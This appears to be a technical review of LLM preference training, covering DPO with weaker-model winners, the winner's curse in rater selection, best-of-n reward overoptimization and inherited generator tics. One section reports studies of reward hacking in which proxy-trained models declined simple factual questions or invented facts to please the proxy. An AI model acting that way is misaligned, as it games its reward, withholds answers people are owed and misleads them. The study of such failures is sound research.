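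In their largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models and paid roughly $10,000 to have GPT-4o rate the answers. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every winner from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and every loser from the 1.5B version, without using ratings to choose them. The starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO raised that average to 63.0 with the original data and 63.4 with the new pairs. GPT-4o gave the new winners an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original winners.

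The Qwen winners came from a model that is better at math than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice Tülu's 31.2, so the trained model's score of 42.6 might have come from a better teacher. Other results are harder to explain this way. Training with winners from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scores 75.7 on GSM8K, raised Tülu's score on that benchmark from 76.0 to 81.5. Winners from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose average is 11.4 points below Tülu's, raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points.

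### Why subtracting a weaker model can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for logistic regression. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes using a vector of weights, and accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and a correct vector θ*. The student learns to prefer the labels of the stronger teacher, θ_c, to those of the weaker one, θ_r. On average, each update moves it in the direction

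θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the first and second teachers make with θ*. The update's component along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. A student trained only on the stronger teacher's labels would eventually become a copy of that teacher.

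The rest of the update comes from errors that the teachers don't share. Training improves the student at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀N

where α₀ is the student's own cosine and N measures how far these errors point the same way as the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero. For an 80% accurate student and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The student must also stop in time, because the teachers' errors take over if training goes on too long.

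This proof assumes that the teachers are drawn at random from all classifiers with a given accuracy. Language models trained on much the same web pages are not random in this sense, and may well share mistakes with the student.

### The case for better winners

Pan and colleagues emphasize absolute quality. Their theory describes the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss on a given set of pairs. If π_w is the distribution of winners and π_l the distribution of losers, this is

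π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to 1. An answer's weight grows if it is more common among winners than among losers. The formula doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that the winner and loser of a pair are independent, given the prompt. Real comparisons violate this, since a very good loser can normally lose only to something better still.

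The violation can be mild. Suppose a generator writes two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 and the generator as reference, DPO on real comparisons would favor the better answer by odds of 2.72 to 1. If the developer instead paired each winner with a random loser from the file, the formula would apply exactly and the odds would be 2.56 to 1.

When β = 1 and the losers come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and ideal DPO produces the winner distribution, as ideal SFT on the winners does. When the losers are the answers that actually lost the comparisons, DPO moves the model further than SFT does. For example, the three-grade generator with a 75% accurate rater gives a file in which 28% of winners are good. With that file's winner and loser shares, β = 1 and the generator as reference, the formula gives a model that writes good answers 40% of the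 time.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the winners limits DPO, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a trained model to write much better answers than the winners. Their formula doesn't imply this. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and the model is right 80% of the time, the winners 70% and the losers 60%. A right answer is then 70/60 times as common among winners as among losers, and a wrong answer is 30/40 times as common. With β = 1, the formula gives a model that is right 86% of the time, whereas ideal SFT on the winners would bring it down to 70%. This calculation, which neither paper makes, shows that the main result of Geng and colleagues follows from the theory of Pan and colleagues.

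At β = 0.1, a typical setting, the same formula predicts more than 99% accuracy. Real training yields much lower accuracy, partly because developers stop long before the optimum and partly because two models differ in much more than how often they are right.

Pan and colleagues' experiments support their view more strongly. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and used a reward model to sort five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst answer was always the loser, replacing low-tier winners with the best answers raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always the winner, changing the loser moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

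Improving the preferred responses also widens the quality gap between them and the rejected ones, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

### Testing whether the findings conflict

Both groups find that winners of modest quality can help. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, even low-tier winners from UltraFeedback raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8. Both also find that widening the quality gap between winner and loser eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in every possible way. Results improved with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. If most of the pairs that Pan and colleagues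 built were already beyond that point, widening the gap further would have added little. This is a guess, because the two groups used different scales.

The findings on winner quality are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues describe a threshold near the level of the model in training. Winners well below it, such as those from Qwen's 1.5B model, gave less improvement than the quality gap between them and the losers predicted. Raising winner quality above the threshold added little. Pan and colleagues saw no such plateau, but their reward scores alone don't show which tiers lie above Tülu's level. If the low tiers lie below it, both research groups would expect better winners to help.

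The choice of benchmark accounts for part of the difference. In the comparison where better winners added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, they added 3.0 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues report an average over eleven benchmarks, which would show a much smaller effect. But the choice of benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because their Qwen pairs also beat the original Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1 to 32.8, despite having worse winners.

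*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test because both answers in each pair came from the model being trained. The model's own level is therefore the average reward. The researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, the average, and those one and two standard deviations above and below the average. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on these datasets.

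None of the 84 results was worse than the starting model, even when the winner was below the model's own average, which agrees with Geng and colleagues. With the loser held two standard deviations below average, scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose steadily as the winner improved, and kept rising once the winner was above the model's own level, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. Weak winners are therefore enough for some improvement under DPO, and better winners improve the model more, at least on open-ended requests.

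### What the rejected answer contributes

How much SFT misses by ignoring the loser depends on where the loser comes from.

In DPO, the losing answers can contribute almost nothing to training. When the current model keeps generating new losers, each answer appears as a loser with the same probability that the model writes it, so the pushes away from individual losers cancel on average, at least to a first approximation. DPO in that setting is therefore nearly the same as SFT on the winners. Pan and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, where SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 37.6.

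In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with losers from other models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct code from GPT-4o, then ran DPO with further GPT-4o answers as winners. For each model size, they varied only the losers, all of which failed at least one test. In all 18 combinations with losers from a smaller model, the student did better than it did with losers from a model its own size. The 14B student solved the problem in 59.73% of attempts when trained with losers from a model its own size, and in 63.28% when trained with losers from a 1B Llama model.

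Cai and colleagues then tested what makes the losers useful. Gibberish of the same length added little to SFT on the winners, except for the 7B student. Real losers paired with the wrong prompts did better than gibberish at every size, and they still did better, by up to 0.73 points, after Cai and colleagues scrambled the order of the code tokens. Losers also worked better when the student assigned them low probability, which Cai and colleagues confirmed by choosing among several answers from the same generator. A student's own mistakes tend to share most of their text with a good answer, so lowering their probability gives less useful contrast.

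Pan and colleagues found a small effect, which is compatible with these results because they varied the loser's score, whereas Cai and colleagues used only wrong losers and varied the source. A worse loser isn't necessarily more informative. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about three points higher with losers two standard deviations below average than with the usual pairing of the best and worst answers. A loser too close to the winner lowered the score much more, from 48.2% to 34.6%.

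The losing answer in a pair can also be too good. Tülu's average fell when Geng and colleagues trained it on winning answers from the 72B Qwen model paired with losing answers from the 32B or 14B models. Training reduced the probability of both answers, and since even the losing ones were much better than Tülu's own writing, the model may have unlearned good behavior.

### Replications on newer models

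Several groups have since repeated the comparison of SFT and DPO on stronger models. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers from two small reasoning models, s1-7B and s1-3B. SFT on the 7B model's answers reduced its accuracy in mathematics, while DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on checked answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. When they kept the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones and took the preferred answers from increasingly strong models, results in mathematics barely changed, but results in science and coding kept improving. The preferred answers got better and the quality gap within each pair widened at the same time, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

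*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using the method in a full-scale release. The developers found that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3-32B made their model worse. They then paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B and ran DPO on the pairs. For the 32B model, this raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. It also lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6.

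Sun and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B with preference pairs from three families of weaker models. The best set raised its average on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning from 72.5 to 77.2, and the same pairs raised Tülu 3's 8B model from 69.3 to 74.5. On search tasks, SFT on the preferred outputs from Qwen3-4B left the student worse than before training. Plain DPO had a drawback on these tasks too, lowering the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues restored it by adding some SFT on the preferred outputs to the loss. These outputs had passed a format check, so they could serve as demonstrations of format even though SFT on them alone made the student worse.

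Two models of different sizes don't always make a useful pair. In the same study, pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search agents, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a preference dataset with answers from many models, ranked by a model judge, and replaced its answers with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. The original data improved all six models they trained. The new pairs made three of them worse, and the other three improved much less or not at all. In a test on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while pairs from single families left it almost unchanged.

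Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two generators' habits that are unrelated to quality. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of pairs, so length alone was usually enough to identify the winner. Using more generators, still without a judge, helped three of the four models they tried it on, but less than the judged data did. Their results show that a stronger model's answer can differ from a weaker model's in ways unrelated to quality, and that DPO learns those differences too. They don't overturn the positive findings, which come from several groups and larger students.

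### Winners above and below the trained model's level

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred outputs often works despite this selection bias. Llama 2 and ReST both used it to improve models. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Pan and colleagues, SFT on the best answers raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 35.8, nearly as high as the score with DPO.

These successes mostly used winners that were better than the trained model's usual answers. SFT moves a model toward its demonstrations, so whether it improves the model depends on their absolute quality. Geng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Tülu on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu, and stronger Qwen models helped more. Lee and colleagues similarly found that SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved Nemotron-8B, while SFT on s1-7B's answers did not.

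If the generator is the model in training, even a somewhat unreliable rater will pick winners that are better than the model's average, but the gain from one pairwise choice is small, as the Preferred-FT results showed. If the generator is weaker, selection must first close the gap between the two models. Suppose both models' answer quality is normally distributed with the same spread, and the generator's average is one standard deviation lower. A perfect rater choosing between two answers raises the average by only 0.56 standard deviations, which leaves the winners 0.44 below the average of the model in training. The developer would need the best of four answers to match that average, and the best of more than four to improve on it.

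DPO has no such break-even point. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, DPO with winners from a 3B model improved Tülu more than SFT on answers from a 72B model did. This comparison somewhat favors DPO, because they reported the best of several DPO datasets for each generator, and Tülu had already learned from strong demonstrations.

SFT on a stronger model's outputs can fail too. Qwen3-32B scores higher than the Olmo 3 models did after their own SFT on most of the benchmarks in the Olmo 3 report, yet training an Olmo 3 model to copy its reasoning made that model worse. The Olmo developers took this as a sign that their model had learned most of what it could from imitation. A developer needs an absolute measure of the winning answers and of the trained model's own answers on the same prompts, because the generator's benchmark scores and win rate aren't enough to predict whether SFT will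 help. Even with that measure, only a training run shows whether copying the winners helps.

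## The winner's curse: rater errors that are selected along with quality

A rater's judgement of an answer combines the answer's true quality with *rater error*, the part of the judgement that doesn't reflect quality. High quality and favorable error both help an answer win, so winners tend to have both. On average, winners are therefore worse than they looked, which is called the *winner's curse*. A developer who overlooks it will overestimate how far the winners are above the trained model's level.

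### Auctions, options and noisy scores

The name comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Suppose several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner is likely to be a company that estimated too high. *On Competitive Bidding* builds a mathematical model of such sales that supports the engineers' hypothesis. Thaler suggests a classroom version in which students bid for a jar of coins. The winning bid is usually above the jar's value, even though the average bid is usually below it. The engineers also claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. According to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often disputed whether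 the curse occurs in practice.

When developers compare outputs, one rater judges several items, whereas in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one item. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, study the rater's situation, in which a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate. In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, and all of it is error. This average overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's numbers in 2007.

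Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, describes both situations with one model. If all bidders share the same bias, the bidder with the largest error wins. Outputs also differ in true quality, so the winning output tends to have both higher quality and a more favorable rating error than its rivals.

*Regression to the mean* is the more general tendency for an extreme score on a noisy measure to be followed by a less extreme one. It occurs whether or not anyone picks a winner, and it applies to low scores too, so losing answers are on average better than they looked.

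*Regressional Goodhart* is the same arithmetic applied to optimization. It is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) takes the term from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the simplest case, a proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise. Optimizing the proxy raises both the true reward and the noise, so the true reward improves less than the proxy does. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart refer to the same shortfall, which is explained by regression to the mean.

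### How large the gap is when errors are normal

Suppose the true quality of a generator's answers to one prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and a rater's impression of each answer is its true quality plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation t. The impressions then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²).

The rater picks the better-looking of two answers. Two draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, a fact that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in a proof. The winner is half that distance above the midpoint of the pair, and the midpoint is on average the generator's mean. The winner therefore looks better than the generator's average answer by

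√(s² + t²) / √π

Only part of this advantage is real. Among answers that look better than average by a given amount, the mean true advantage is a fixed fraction of that amount:

λ = s² / (s² + t²)

This fraction also appears in the formula that Gao and colleagues give for regressional Goodhart. The rater chooses by impression alone, so it applies to winners too, and the winner's true advantage is

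s² / (√(s² + t²) · √π)

With s = t = 1, the winner's expected rating is 0.80 above the mean, but its expected quality is 0.40 above. The other 0.40 is the average rater error in its favor. The loser's expected rating and quality are below the mean by the same amounts.

By a standard formula for correlated normal variables, the rater picks the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√λ)/π, which is 75% when s = t. RAFT's reward model agreed with human choices about 75% of the time. If those choices had measured quality perfectly, half of its winners' apparent advantage would have been error. But human choices also contain errors, so the agreement rate doesn't determine λ.

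With n answers, the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution replaces the factor 1/√π, or 0.56. The table shows how much better the winner is than the generator's average answer, in standard deviations of true quality. Accuracy is how often the rater picks the better answer of a pair.

| Answers compared | Looks better by (75% accuracy) | Is better by (75% accuracy) | Looks better by (90% accuracy) | Is better by (90% accuracy) |
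|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.64 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the average maximum approaches √(2 log n) for large n. The real advantage and the illusory part therefore both grow slowly and without limit, in a constant ratio. Under these assumptions, a larger batch always gives a better winner, but the developer overestimates it by more.

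### Unequal and heavy-tailed errors

Larger batches can make winners worse if the rater makes larger errors on bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this can happen even with normally distributed scores, when the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct. A reward model's scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the higher-scoring of two answers raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 59%. The highest-scoring answer is correct 58% of the time when chosen from four, about 40% when chosen from 16 and 11% when chosen from 100. The share falls because wrong answers' scores vary more, so most of the very high scores belong to wrong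 answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version in *Whether or Where?* (2026). If errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, then as n grows, the winner's quality approaches the level at which errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations, best-of-n declined in this way even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

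The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose an answer scores 10 points above average. It could be a good answer with an error of 8 or an average one with an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 or 2, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 8, so the answer is probably good. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the two explanations are almost equally likely and the score reveals little. Gui and colleagues work out what happens when quality has an upper limit and errors don't depend on it:

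- With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising toward the best the generator can write.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off above the generator's average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually falls back to the generator's average.

These problems grow with batch size because best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores. The highest-scoring of 64 outputs is above the 99th percentile about half the time, compared with 2% of the time for the higher-scoring of two. Errors confined to extreme scores are therefore much less likely to affect a pairwise comparison than a selection from the large batches developers use to find better demonstrations.

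To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct more often than the generator's average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, results on those problems peaked at the best of two and were 5.9 percentage points lower at the best of 32. With three others, including the very large Nemotron-340B, any selection lowered results, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These findings are encouraging for most uses of reward models, but the tests left out open-ended requests, for which no one can check the answers.

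### When a label carries no score

Someone might object that a pairwise label contains no score that could overstate an answer's quality, because the rater says only which answer is better, not by how much.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies choose among tested options, define three quantities that help to answer this:

- The *selective winner's curse* is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value.
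- The *global winner's curse* is the chosen option's estimated value minus the true value of the best option.
- *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one.

The selective curse minus the global curse therefore equals regret. In the example with s = t = 1, the winner looks 0.80 better than average but is actually 0.40 better, while the truly better answer of each pair averages 0.56. The selective curse is therefore 0.40, the global curse 0.23 and regret 0.17, all calculated before rounding. Smith and Winkler's three worthless options have a curse of 0.85 but no regret, because every choice is equally good.

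The objection holds for the selective and global curses, which require an estimated value, but regret requires only a choice. In this example, the regret from SFT on the winners is 0.17 per demonstration, whether or not the rater gave any scores.

The errors also affect which features the winners have. An error that has nothing to do with the text, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, weakens selection but doesn't favor any feature, so across thousands of prompts such errors teach the model no particular habit. But many errors depend on the text. Suppose half of a generator's answers have a confident tone that is unrelated to their quality, and the rater overvalues that tone by one standard deviation of quality. With s = t = 1 otherwise, a confident answer beats a plain one 69% of the time, and 60% of winners are confident. Collecting more comparisons from the same rater only makes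 the model learn this preference more precisely.

Adding raters may not remove the winner's curse. Arbuzov shows that averaging raters' judgements removes independent errors but leaves any bias they share. Averaging twelve raters whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent raters would, although it cuts random noise to 29% of one rater's. Language models trained on similar data could easily share biases to this extent, so agreement among several model judges can be misleading.

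Many developers also turn judgements into numbers later, for example to apply a minimum score, and the overstatement then returns. With s = t, an answer that scores at the 99th percentile has an expected true quality at only the 95th. Answers that pass a strict cutoff, as in ReST or *RubricHub*, are therefore likely to be less exceptional than their scores. Weighting demonstrations by score has the same weakness, because the answers with the highest scores also have the largest expected errors.

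Progress reports can also be too optimistic if the same judge picks the winners and grades the trained model. Suppose a reward model correctly picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time and always gives the same text the same score. Under the normal model, an ideal SFT model would win 66.7% of comparisons with the generator when this reward model judges them, but 61.5% when a perfect judge does. The three-grade example gave the opposite result because its 75% rater made new random errors in every comparison, which pull any win rate toward one half. A reward model repeats its errors when it scores the same text again, so a model that learns to write the winning text also scores higher because of the errors that helped that text win. A new score from an independent judge would not include this gain.

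### Hu and Tang's experiment with selected instructions

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the winner's curse directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They selected instructions rather than demonstrations and didn't train a model on the ones they chose, so the study is evidence about selection but not about SFT.

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a small Qwen model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote up to four new versions of the instruction. The program scored each version on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. It then repeated this with the same selection set. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items held out from selection. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving the word problems in GSM8K.

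Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. They define *inflation* as the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. Across the four combinations, inflation averaged 13–20 points with 16 selection items and 1–5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

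A gain is overstated by the final instruction's inflation minus the starting instruction's inflation, because the starting instruction's score on the selection set can also be too high or too low.

The noise model fitted well when Hu and Tang applied it to single decisions. They split the held-out items into a simulated selection set and a checking set, picked the best version of each generation on the selection set, and compared its lead over the average version on both sets. The model predicts what fraction of the measured lead is real, as λ does above. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, its predictions were off by 0.064 on average with normally distributed effects, and by 0.034 with the actual distribution of effects. With 16 items, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the setting. Because the predictions used inputs from the same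 data, this tests the model's form more than its ability to forecast.

A harder test used estimates from an earlier pilot to predict how much the loops would overstate their first accepted changes. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 items they were 0.1 and 1.3. Some predictions for individual datasets were much less accurate. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, although each single-dataset figure is based on only a handful of changes. The model also doesn't cover later generations, in which the current instruction has already benefited from lucky errors on the same items.

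Most of the other hypotheses failed, at least in part:

- A larger selection set was supposed to raise held-out accuracy. It did on TREC, where the smaller model's gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K.
- Earlier runs on Banking77 with 16 items had made the instruction worse. In the main study, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.
- A rule that accepted a change only if a statistical model predicted a real gain ended 2.1 points below simply keeping the best score. It was significantly worse on GSM8K.
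- Choosing a version on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below simply keeping the best score, also within chance.

Modeling the curse accurately therefore didn't improve selection. This may be partly because an instruction that scored well by luck is hard to replace, which already makes the simple rule conservative.

The bias was large partly because most changes were harmful. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. A change that lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error still looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the error in its favor averages 1.53 standard deviations. Any filter on a weak generator's answers has the same problem, since the bad answers that pass are the ones with the largest rating errors in their favor.

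Hu and Tang used a newer Qwen model and found similar bias in GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions. With 16 validation items, the gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points by GEPA's own scores but 1.2 points on held-out data. On TREC, the gain was 38.8 points by GEPA's scores and 19.2 points on held-out data.

The size of these effects doesn't transfer to demonstrations. Each loop ended with a single instruction, so one lucky score could decide the result. SFT uses thousands of winning outputs, so their unrelated errors largely average out, but errors that correlate with a feature of the text remain.

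### Best-of-n against a reward model

Research on reward models has measured what happens when selection becomes very strong. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy models on its labels. For each prompt, a proxy picked the best of n outputs and the gold model graded the choice. Gold reward first rose with n and then fell, while the proxy's own scores kept climbing. The results fitted the formula

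R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the generator, calculated from n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed quality and independent normal noise, gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also acknowledge that the noise may not fit their assumptions, and the later work on unequal and heavy-tailed errors shows how that could cause a fall.

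Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and batches of up to 8,192 answers. They trained the proxies on numbers of comparisons ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted the results about equally well.

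The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. A reward model can still be useful with this much noise because it learns from many comparisons, and random errors partly cancel. If developers ran SFT directly on the winners of those comparisons, about a third of the demonstrations would be the worse answer of their pair. Training a reward model and using it to select demonstrations can therefore reduce random errors, but it doesn't correct a preference that all the labels share.

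*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) found that by the end of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7% to 39%. The normal model predicts a constant share, so training had exposed errors that ordinary outputs rarely trigger. Gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, which the paper attributes to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

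What the models learned depended on which errors the proxy made. One proxy, built on a Llama model, favored answers that looked diligent and didn't check facts. Models trained against it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21% before this training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Another proxy, built on a Qwen model, favored confident details. Models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before.

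Best-of-n exploited these preferences less than reinforcement learning did. When a Qwen model was trained against the Qwen proxy with reinforcement learning, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched reward by the end of training. Under best-of-n, formatting accounted for none of it, because best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model already writes.

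## Generator traits that winners carry with them

A rater can choose only among texts that the generator writes, so winners carry the generator's habits. A *generator trait* is a habit of wording, form or reasoning that a generator shows more often than an expert would. The definition uses an expert for comparison because many habits suit their task. For wording, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends a baseline of writing with a similar purpose and audience. An omission can also be a trait, such as the missing question about kidney disease in the painkiller example.

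A rater may notice a trait, such as a stock greeting, without caring about it. The rater may also mildly like a trait, as many raters like bullet points. Other traits are invisible to a rater comparing two answers. Some of these are statistical patterns that no reader would notice, and others are ordinary words whose overuse shows only across many answers.

### Inheritance and selection in one round

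Suppose a share f of a generator's outputs have a trait, and outputs with it beat outputs without it with probability w. Both outputs in a pair have the trait with probability f², and then the winner must have it. Exactly one has it with probability 2f(1 − f), and then the winner has it with probability w. The share among winners is therefore

f² + 2f(1 − f)w = f + f(1 − f)(2w − 1)

On the right, f is the inherited part, which would be there even if the developer picked winners by coin flip. The rest is the selected part, which the rater's choices add or remove. With f = 5% and w = 0.6, the share among winners is 5.95%, of which 5 percentage points are inherited and 0.95 are selected.

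| Share of the generator's outputs | Rater always rejects the trait | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Rater always prefers the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 5.95% | 9.75% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 95% | 95.95% | 99.75% |

Irrelevant and invisible traits normally have w = 0.5, so selection doesn't change how common they are. A very common trait persists even if the rater always prefers outputs without it, because both outputs in most pairs have it. Selection affects rare traits more, especially in large batches. If the rater always prefers a trait found in 5% of outputs, it appears in 56% of the winners chosen from batches of 16.

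The formula applies even when the rater has no preference for the trait. If a generator's longer answers are also more accurate, a rater who favors accuracy but is indifferent to length will still pick them more often, so the winners will be longer on average.

### What a pairwise loss cancels

SFT on winning answers copies in full the traits they inherit from their generator, whereas a pairwise loss largely ignores those traits. In DPO, a trait that adds the same amount to both answers' log-probabilities cancels out, as a shared opening sentence does. SFT raises the trait's probability regardless of what the losing answer contains.

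When only one answer in a pair has the trait, DPO pushes the model toward the trait if that answer won and away from it if it lost, so much of the effect cancels across the dataset. In the 5% example, 5.95% of winners and 4.05% of losers have the trait. SFT trains only on the winners, so 5.95% of its examples have the trait, while DPO's initial push on the trait depends on the gap of 1.9 percentage points. The gap is zero for a trait that is irrelevant to which answer wins.

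DPO can do more harm than SFT on winners when the rater likes a trait. Pan and colleagues' formula for ideal DPO, applied to these shares with the generator as the reference model, gives 7.3% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the trait also increased in the experiment where DPO, trained to prefer three bold headings over two, produced 81 headings per answer. SFT on winners keeps every habit at about the generator's rate, while DPO changes most habits little and exaggerates the few that helped an answer win.

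### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming, since a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

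The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

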